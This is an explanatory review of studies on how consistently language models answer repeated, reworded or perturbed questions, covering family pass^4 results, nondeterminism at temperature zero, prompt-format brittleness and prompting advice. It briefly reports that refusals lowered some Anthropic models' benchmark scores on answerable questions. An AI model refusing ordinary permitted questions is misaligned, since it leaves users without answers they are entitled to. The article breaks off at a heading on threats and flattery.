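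Family pass@4 estimates the chance that at least one of those 16 answers is correct. It was 98.5% or higher for all 18 models, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying capability is rarely why leading models fail. That conclusion is generous, because a high score shows only that a model can do some version of the task. A model that always answers one prompt in a family correctly and always fails the other three still scores 100%. Ordinary pass@4, which treats each prompt separately, is a better test of whether the model could have answered the prompt it failed.

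The table gives the results for the five best models and two others.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
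| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but scored only 80.5% to 92.4% on whole families. With 136 families, these models' family scores have a margin of error of about four to six percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar scores could be due to chance. Refusals lowered the scores of some Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on family pass^4 and would have scored 67.4% if the researchers had counted its refusals as correct.

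### Whether the errors are independent

Family pass^4 requires sixteen correct answers in a row and pass@1 requires only one, so family pass^4 would be lower even if every error were random. Comparing the scores with what random errors would produce shows how the errors are distributed.

If every answer from GPT-6.2 Astra independently had the same 97.8% chance of being correct, the chance of 16 correct answers would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. The model actually scored 92.4%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the same calculation gives 49%, but the model scored 80.5%. Both models answered far more families consistently than independent errors would allow, so their errors must be concentrated on a minority of the questions.

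The errors could be concentrated in whole families, which would suggest that a model lacks a skill, or in single prompts. To find out which, Kelly and colleagues calculated a different baseline from each model's actual pass^4, assuming only that success on one prompt in a family is independent of success on the other three. For Gemini 4 Carbon, this gives 0.938 to the fourth power, or 77.4%. The next table shows both calculations for the same seven models.

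| | All 16 answers independent | Only the four prompts independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 49% | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 70% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 8% | 19% |

For the six stronger models, the second column is within four points of the actual score, so nearly all the clustering happens on single prompts. A model that gets a prompt wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, but it will probably still answer the similar prompts in the family correctly. If models failed families as a whole, the family score would be close to the pass^4 for single prompts, which is 93.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its actual score is only about a fifth of the way from 77.4% to 93.8%. Among the 12 best models,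 61% to 85% of families with any failure had failures on just one prompt. Flash-Lite's errors cluster somewhat more by family, as expected of a small model that lacks some of the skills.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows the pattern most clearly. It gave 73 wrong answers out of 3,264, and its averages are possible only if 66 of those came from eleven prompts that it failed on all six attempts. This makes it very close to the imaginary Model Y, which always solves some tasks and always fails the rest, so asking again would almost never reveal one of its mistakes. Weaker models vary much more. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from systematic errors, on prompts that a model failed every time, and the other half came from sampling errors, on prompts that it failed only some of the time.

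Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three prompts combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family for ambiguity and found none. A few faulty reference answers may remain elsewhere in the test, since a second model reviewed the wrong answers and judged about 3% of them possibly correct. That share could be higher for the best models, because a faulty reference answer counts against every model and the best models make few other errors.

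Small changes to a question often made the difference between success and failure in these results, which could give defenders of prompting some encouragement. But the changes also altered the task, and they were as likely to hurt as to help. The original question was the worst of the four prompts in about a quarter of the failing families, as chance would predict. Someone writing the worst prompt in a family would have had no obvious way to know that models would fail it.

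### Why extra reasoning helps more with text than with images

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. In 31% of wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in 23% it miscounted objects. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element. These percentages are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sorted the errors into categories. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

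People did best on questions about images, where the models did poorly, and worst on logic and on text that needed careful handling, where the models did well. How easy a question looks to a user is therefore not a safe guide to how reliably a model will answer it.

Most of the models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write out before answering. Raising it increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on tasks that involved looking at pictures. Averaged over all 18 models, high effort added 28.5 percentage points on questions with strict instructions but only 1.9 points on counting objects.

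The letter-counting example in Kalai and colleagues' work suggests a reason. Spelling out a word gives a model the separate letters it needs to count. But if the model's internal version of a picture merges two overlapping keys into one, a longer description may only repeat the mistake. Kelly and colleagues didn't test this explanation, although they did find that overlapping objects often caused errors.

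More reasoning mainly made answers more consistent. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra got 94.9% of single attempts right, and it answered 97.9% of prompts correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4). At its highest tested effort, it got 97.8% of single attempts right, but pass@4 was still 97.9%. The extra reasoning removed most of the errors that came and went between attempts, but barely changed the share of prompts that the model failed all four times. It made no measurable difference for some other models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which did as well at low effort as at high.

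These results show that a user can remove many errors on text by changing the effort setting, without supplying any new facts. That setting isn't part of the prompt's wording, so asking a model to think carefully might not have the same effect.

Reasoning can also go wrong at the last step. In 132 of the cases where a model failed a prompt, it made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, it worked out the correct result but then wrote a different final answer. Small models made most of these 132 mistakes. In another 8% of wrong answers, the question had changed a crucial detail, and the model solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. These errors fit Aboulalaâ's point that a familiar falsehood is a likely continuation, and they can easily recur on every attempt.

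OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether expressing doubt is a useful sign of error.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The models in Google DeepMind's test ran at default settings, so sampling could change the answer from one attempt to the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random sampling, but rounding can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs.

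A model's calculations use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. Real computers keep more digits, but a model does an enormous number of additions for each token, so small differences still arise.

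*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, shows that the main cause of this isn't that chips do many calculations at once, as engineers often say. The order of additions could change every time if each part of a chip added in its result as soon as it finished, but the standard software for running a language model avoids such additions. The company's engineers multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

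The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server processes together. A company's server combines requests from several users into a batch to save time. With a large batch, each processing core can take a different request and add up its numbers from beginning to end. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The server would give the same answer again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't control what others send.

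The engineers tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Further differences appeared later.

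Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers. The new versions always add in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. With them, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The new versions were also slower. In a separate test, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new versions, or 42 after the engineers had improved one of them.

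According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on the method within weeks. However, users of a commercial chatbot can't install such a program on the company's servers, so only the company can decide to use it. The guarantee also applies only to one combination of hardware and software, so a different chip or a new version of the software can still change the result.

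Rounding can affect accuracy as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% when researchers changed the batch size and the number and type of chips, even though they always took the most probable token. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write a long chain of text before they answer, and an early difference can change the rest of it.

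Sampling usually causes much more variation than rounding does. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced roughly five to seven different texts per prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B produced two or three. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run of either model produced a new text. The study is small, and because it counted any change of wording as a difference, it doesn't measure how often the answers themselves changed.

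### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

In the Feynman experiment, the responses gave two different versions of the birthplace, but both were true, since Queens is part of New York City. Responses can also be identical and false, because software that always does the additions in the same order will reproduce a false answer as exactly as a true one.

Deterministic software can even make a model look more reliable without making it more accurate. Computers produce random numbers from a starting number called a seed. If an engineer fixes the seed and the software is deterministic, each prompt gets the same random numbers every time, and so the same answer, even at a temperature of 1. Model X, the imaginary model with a 70% chance of success on every task, would then become Model Y, solving about 70% of tasks on every attempt and failing the other 30% on every attempt. Its pass^3 would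 rise from 34% to about 70%, but its accuracy would stay the same.

If a model gave each prompt one fixed answer, chosen at random from those it now gives, its pass^4 would on average equal its pass@1. In Google DeepMind's test, this would raise Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's pass^4 from 52.6% to 68.7%, but GPT-6.2 Astra's only from 97.5% to 97.8%, because Astra's answers already hardly vary. Majority voting could do better than a fixed random answer where a model usually gets the question right, but it wouldn't help with the eleven prompts that Astra failed every time.

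Repeatability is still useful for finding out what causes errors. When an engineer changes a prompt and the answer changes, sampling or rounding might be responsible. A deterministic system rules both out, so the new answer must come from the new prompt. But one comparison can't show that the new wording is generally better. The old and new answers may have been nearly tied, so another harmless change to the text could bring back the old answer.

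### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

Laboratory tests usually run all the attempts on a fixed version of a model within a short time. The public uses chatbots over months, while companies update them and the facts change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots under these conditions in 2026.

For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, which gives about 70 answers to each question from each model. They tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a trade-press account of the results.

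In the first phase, the team assessed repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against benchmark answers it had written. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The team judged whether each answer was accurate and up to date, open about its sources and uncertainty, and balanced on questions that matter to democracy. It also judged consistency, meaning whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when the question was asked in different forms. Unlike Nicholson's count of different texts, this standard allows a chatbot to change its wording as long as the substance stays the same.

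The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive ones. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer. Full Fact found other weaknesses more often. Some answers presented old figures or policies as current. Others stated a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

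These results can't show how much of the variation came from chance. An answer might be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday because of random sampling, but the company could also have updated the model overnight, or the chatbot could have found a different web page. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the questions many times on the same day with a known version of the model. Twenty-two questions are also too few to estimate a general error rate.

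The test does reveal errors that repeated runs on a single day would miss. If a government changes a benefit rule in June, a chatbot that gave the right answer in May and repeats it in July is wrong. Deterministic software would preserve that mistake. To correct it, the chatbot has to get the new rule through a search, an updated model or a document that the user supplies. Leaving out that a rule applies only in Scotland is a different kind of error, because the model may well already have the information that the four UK nations have different rules. Naming the nation in the question might then produce the right answer, but only a user who already knows that the rules differ would think to do so.

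## The same question reworded

Running a prompt many times does not show how the results would change if the user had written it differently. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of changes that ought not to matter. On 53 tasks in which a model picks from a fixed set of answers, they kept the instructions, examples and questions the same and changed only the layout, such as the capital letters in labels like "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after a label, the spacing between parts and the numbering of the options. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent layouts.

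The usual effect was much smaller, with a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten layouts across models and tasks. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The gap persisted with larger models, more examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions. Sclar and colleagues couldn't recommend a good layout, because one that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another.

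### How a scoring rule can create apparent sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argued that much of this variation came from how researchers marked the answers. Sclar and colleagues had mainly used software that compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, without the model writing an answer.

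Suppose a question has four options and B is right. With one prompt, the model gives the token "B" a probability of 90%, so the rule marks it correct. With a more conversational prompt, the model would write "The correct answer is B", so it gives "The" a probability of 97% and the letters very little, perhaps 0.2% for A and 0.1% for B. The rule records A and marks the model wrong, although a user would have read the right answer both times.

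Rules that compare a written answer with a reference can fail in a similar way. If the reference is "doctor" and a reworded prompt leads the model to write "physician", a rule that counts matching words gives the answer no credit.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The models were four small open ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates by rewording the original instructions, and all the models ran at temperature zero. The researchers marked the answers by the usual rules, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the reference answer in meaning.

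The marking method made a large difference to the scores of Gemma 2, one of the open models, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under the usual rule, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

The next table shows how closely the rankings of the models matched across templates. A value of 1 means the models ranked in the same order under every template, and a value near 0 means the orders were unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

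| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, usual rules | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the usual scoring rule uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Scoring rules are therefore adequate if they accept every correct form of an answer.

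A judge is also a language model with its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judging prompts with the same meaning on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it had a reference answer to compare with. Its marks closely matched people's, and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge hardly changed the results.

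The last column of the table weakens the conclusion that models are robust to rewording, though the case against rigid scoring is strong. Averaged over the six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same mark under every template, including questions the model got wrong every time. The other 27% were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the mark varied for almost half. Average accuracy can stay the same when individual marks change, because a rewording that spoils five answers may fix five others. Such changes matter to a user who asks one question, even though a researcher comparing models can ignore them.

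### What Brittlebench changes in a prompt

Hua and colleagues tested only clean, well-written prompts. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, also tested prompts with mistakes and clutter. Most of the researchers work at Meta. Their software takes an existing benchmark and makes changes of four kinds, none of which should alter the right answer:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "the".
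- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question, by changing its vocabulary, its grammar or whatever the model likes.

Some of these changes are severe. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting typos, and splitting and merging affect about 30% of words. To check whether the questions were still answerable, the researchers had GPT-5 examine 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes. It found only five that had lost crucial information, for instance because a split had broken up "greater than". Three experts who marked a smaller sample agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

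The main test used six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and general academic knowledge. The researchers tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families and two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They set Claude's temperature to zero and GPT-5's reasoning to minimal.

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind.

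| | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude answered 78.6% of the unchanged questions correctly. Extra runs of spaces between characters lowered its accuracy most, while typos lowered it by 4.3 points and missing common words by 4.6. Spaces around punctuation made almost no difference, and padding with spaces or line breaks slightly raised its accuracy. GPT-5 scored 74.0% on the unchanged questions and 9.3 points lower with typos. Unlike the other models, it also scored about five points lower with each of the three kinds of paraphrase.

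The losses behind these averages varied widely between benchmarks. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% range for GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing was 0.7 to 12.4 points. The range for Claude's loss from word-level changes was 4.2 to 10.1 points, so that loss is much better established.

Combining changes usually made matters worse. Some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on one benchmark by up to about 45%, and the effect of a pair could depend on which change came first. A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

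Word-level changes to the prompt cut Qwen3 32B's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 37% to 1%. The model often copied the prompt's broken spacing into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic was right but the program couldn't run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding text to the prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 12 points and lowered Qwen3 32B's by 11.

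### Dividing variance between questions and prompts

An average drop doesn't show how often individual answers change, so Romanou and colleagues also calculated a brittleness score. They marked each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then split the variance of these marks into two parts. Item variance comes from some questions being harder for the model than others. Prompt variance comes from the same question getting different marks under different wordings.

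Suppose that a model answers four questions, each in four wordings.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | right | 100% |
| Question 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0% |
| Question 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |

The model's accuracy is 50% with every wording, so a comparison of averages would find no sensitivity at all. To get the item variance, we take the difference between each question's share and the overall 50%, square it and average the results:

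(0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125

For the prompt variance, we take the variance within each question, which is its share right multiplied by its share wrong, and average again:

(0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125

The brittleness score is the prompt variance divided by the total, which is 0.125 / 0.25, or 50%. If the model had always answered one of Questions 3 and 4 correctly and the other incorrectly, its accuracy would still be 50% but its brittleness score would be zero.

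In the real test, wording accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Larger open models did not have clearly lower scores than smaller ones. Wording produced over half the variance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on GPQA, while differences between questions produced most of it on the other four benchmarks.

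The score is the share of the total variance in correctness that comes from rewording the prompt, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of the answers change. A model that answers nine out of ten questions correctly in every wording, and the tenth correctly in half of them, has an accuracy of 95% and unstable answers on only one question in ten. Yet its prompt variance is 0.025 and its total variance is 0.0475, which gives a score of 53%. A very accurate model can therefore be more brittle on this measure than a poor one that always fails the same questions.

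The score also depends on which changes the researchers include, since harsher ones would raise it. It leaves out cases in which a new wording replaces one wrong answer with another, so it can understate the effect of rewording.

### What the two studies establish

Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so their prompt variance includes any change that chance would have produced anyway. If Model X, the imaginary model with a 70% chance of success on every task, had the same chance whatever the wording, its answers would still differ from one wording to the next. With many wordings, its brittleness score would be close to 100%. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper limit on the effect of wording. The true effect is probably fairly close to that limit for Claude, which ran at temperature zero, and further below it for a model that samples. Separating the effect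 of wording from chance would require running every wording several times.

Chance is much less of a problem for the drops in accuracy, because random gains and losses mostly cancel out over thousands of questions. Chance is very unlikely to explain Claude's loss of six points or GPT-5's loss of nine.

Rigid scoring might explain part of these differences. In Brittlebench, a model has to put its chosen letter inside a marker, and software reads only what the marker contains. When the prompt included examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Random guessing would earn 20% to 25% on most of these questions, so the model probably often failed to give a readable letter. Such failures may matter to someone who builds a program around the model, but they aren't evidence that the model could no longer find the right answer.

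The experiment on step-by-step reasoning hints at the size of this effect for Claude. For that analysis, the researchers excluded questions for which the software could not extract an answer. Typos, missing common words and extra spaces then lowered Claude's score by an average of 2.8 points when it answered without reasoning, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. The two calculations probably also weighted the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may not account for the whole difference.

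Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the unchanged questions from 92.0% to 93.0%. It also cut the accuracy lost to the three changes by about a seventh, from 2.79 points to 2.38. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated Claude's reasoning about two points lower out of 100 when the question contained such changes. Kelly and colleagues found much larger benefits from reasoning on text questions, but they used the models' effort settings and questions without typos.

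GPT-5 was the most sensitive to paraphrases of the eight models, but this is weak evidence about leading models in normal use because it ran with minimal reasoning. At that setting, it scored lower on the unchanged questions than Qwen3 32B, a far smaller model that reached 81.5%. Many researchers do run GPT-5 this way to save money, but its score might drop less with full reasoning.

Except on GPT-5, the two studies agree that paraphrasing usually has little effect on accuracy. Hua and colleagues found little change in average accuracy when they reworded clean instructions and marked the answers fairly, and paraphrasing lowered the scores of most of the models in Brittlebench by less than a point. Hua's templates did not include the typos and stray characters that lowered scores more in Brittlebench. In both studies, however, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out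 that this may make questions easier by standardising the language, so paraphrases by people, such as doctors rewording a clinical question, could lower accuracy more.

Correcting typos and removing clutter is therefore worthwhile, but rephrasing a question that is already clear usually isn't. Claude's best paraphrase improved its average accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. A different phrasing can still correct an individual answer, as the 27% in Hua's check suggests, but users can't easily tell which questions need one.

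### Explanations inside the model

Three studies from 2026 looked for the cause of prompt sensitivity in the calculations a model makes between prompt and answer. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They converted each head's output into the words it most resembled. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", some heads in Llama 3.1 8B produced words that describe the task, such as "cities", and others produced the answer, "Tokyo".

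Yang and colleagues gave the model 17 simple tasks, some as instructions and some as worked examples. On average, 73% of the heads that described a task were the same for both kinds of prompt. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers took the average activity of the heads during successful prompts, amplified it and inserted it while the model processed prompts that had failed. This corrected some of the answers and made the heads that retrieve answers more likely to produce the right one.

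An unclear prompt can also activate heads for a different task. The researchers gave the model the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by "Bluesmobile", and wanted the maker, Dodge. But North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the model answered "America". A user could fix this by choosing a clearer example.

This is good evidence that a model may have an answer and fail to give it because of the prompt. However, it covers only tasks that can be described in a word or two, and the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. The repair also required access to the model's internal activity and a set of prompts already known to succeed.

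Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation that applies to typos as well. At each layer of a network, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, its internal state. If a new wording moves this state only a short distance, the probability of the answer can't change much. Liu and Chu express this as an approximate limit:

change in log probability ≤ steepness × distance between the two states

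Steepness is how fast the log probability changes as the state moves. If the steepness is 2 and the distance is 0.1, the log probability can change by at most 0.2, so an answer with a probability of 50% can rise to at most about 61%. With a distance of 1, the probability can change by a factor of more than seven, so the limit rules out very little.

Liu and Chu measured these distances in 11 small models with up to 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. In Llama 3.2 3B, two prompts with the same meaning started close together and ended about 70 units apart. An image classifier instead moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. The comparison is uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image network's states to a standard length but not the language models'. A high limit also means only that the answer could change a lot. Their explanation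 has better support from a more direct test, in which the model became less sensitive to wording when they forced the distance between two prompts to zero at a chosen layer.

Typos changed the model's internal state more than changes to spacing and punctuation did, and paraphrases changed it least. This fits the results of Brittlebench. A misspelt word often breaks into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

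Even a matching pair of answers can conceal instability, according to Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They measured how combinations of words affect a model's preference for the right answer. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. If v is the model's score for the right answer with certain words visible and the others masked, the effect of the combination is

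v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither word)

One example asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model from the correct answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the combined effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the model had effectively lost the connection that gave the right answer.

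In several cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important word combinations still changed substantially. Getting the same answer from two wordings therefore gives a user limited assurance about a third. Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found less instability in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt contained examples. But these factors mainly stabilized combinations of a few words, which were already the most stable, and did little for the longer combinations, which changed most.

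### Training models to ignore wording

Developers might remove prompt sensitivity by training a model on many wordings of each question. Qin and colleagues' finding about instruction-trained models seems encouraging, but *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cautions that low sensitivity in a trained model doesn't show how much the training changed that sensitivity. To find out, researchers have to measure the same model's sensitivity before and after training.

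*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several training methods under the same conditions. The methods did better than ordinary training, but the gap between the best and worst prompts remained at 40% to 57% of performance. Two specialised methods, which add a penalty during training when the model treats equivalent prompts differently, often did no better than simply using one template in each batch of training examples. The penalties reduced the differences they targeted, but the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks.

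One reason is that training on different wordings of the same example can change a model's parameters in conflicting ways. In his master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) calculated how each wording of a training example would adjust the parameters of a small Llama model. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings would cause changes in opposite directions, and averaging the changes across wordings reduced their size by about a fifth.

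Sadrieh adjusts each parameter only in the direction that prevails. If training on three wordings would change a parameter by +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is about +0.3. His method discards the −4 and averages the other two, giving +2.5. On two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, this and a related method roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question. They had no such advantage on two models with 8 billion parameters, for which he trained only a small set of added parameters. The overall gap between the best and worst templates hardly changed on any of the models.

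The thesis also helps to explain why nobody has found a wording that always works. Sadrieh calculated that, on average, 54% of the variation on individual questions would remain after allowing for some templates being better than others overall. On some tasks the figure was over 70%. The best template for one question was often a poor one for another. His scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they are open to Hua and colleagues' objection, although in the outputs he inspected the model always gave one of the permitted answers.

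Some of those outputs came from six questions about cause and effect that a conventionally trained model had answered very inconsistently. After training with Sadrieh's method, the model answered four of the six the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

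## Popular prompting techniques under repeated trials

Much popular advice about prompting recommends being polite, promising a reward, telling the model it is an expert or asking it to think step by step to get better answers. Trying one of these once proves little, because answers to the same prompt vary from run to run. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of a series from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) therefore asked each question 100 times with each prompt.

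### Politeness and formatting over 100 runs

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both at temperature zero, answered the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, on which people with doctorates in the relevant science score about 65%. The standard prompt asked for the correct answer and ended with an instruction to state it in a fixed form. One variation dropped that instruction. Another opened with "Please answer the following question", and a third with "I order you to answer the following question".

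The researchers counted the questions that a model got right in at least 51 of the 100 runs, at least 90, and all 100. The table gives approximate results for GPT-4o, calculated from the published differences between each score and the 25% expected from guessing.

| Prompt | Right on at least 51 runs | Right on at least 90 runs | Right on all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with format instruction | 47% | 36% | 30% |
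| Without format instruction | 46% | 30% | 22% |
| Polite | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| Commanding | 49% | 33% | 22% |

The threshold affected the results more than the prompt did. For GPT-4o, the polite and commanding prompts did not differ significantly at any threshold. Both did significantly worse than the standard prompt at the two stricter thresholds, but neither differed significantly from the prompt without the format instruction. For GPT-4o mini, the polite prompt scored about seven points higher than the commanding one, but only at the lowest threshold.

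Meincke and colleagues point out that at the strictest threshold, neither model significantly beat the 25% expected from guessing. This comparison is harsh because a guesser would score 25% only by picking one answer to each question and repeating it every time. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

Without the format instruction, GPT-4o scored about nine points lower at the strictest threshold and GPT-4o mini about twelve points lower, but there was no significant difference at the lowest threshold. The instruction seems to have made correct answers more consistent without greatly increasing the number of questions the models usually got right. Marking errors could explain part of this. If software misreads one of 100 correct, freely worded answers to a question, that question no longer has a perfect score but still counts as usually right.

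Success rates on single questions changed much more than the averages. Switching between "Please" and "I order you" changed GPT-4o's success rate on one question by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Together, the twenty questions with the largest changes, ten in each direction, shifted the average over all 198 questions by only 0.4 points. The models ran at temperature zero, so a likely explanation is that their candidate answers to these questions were nearly tied.

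Both models date from 2024, and neither reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI has since replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

### Threats, flattery and promised rewards

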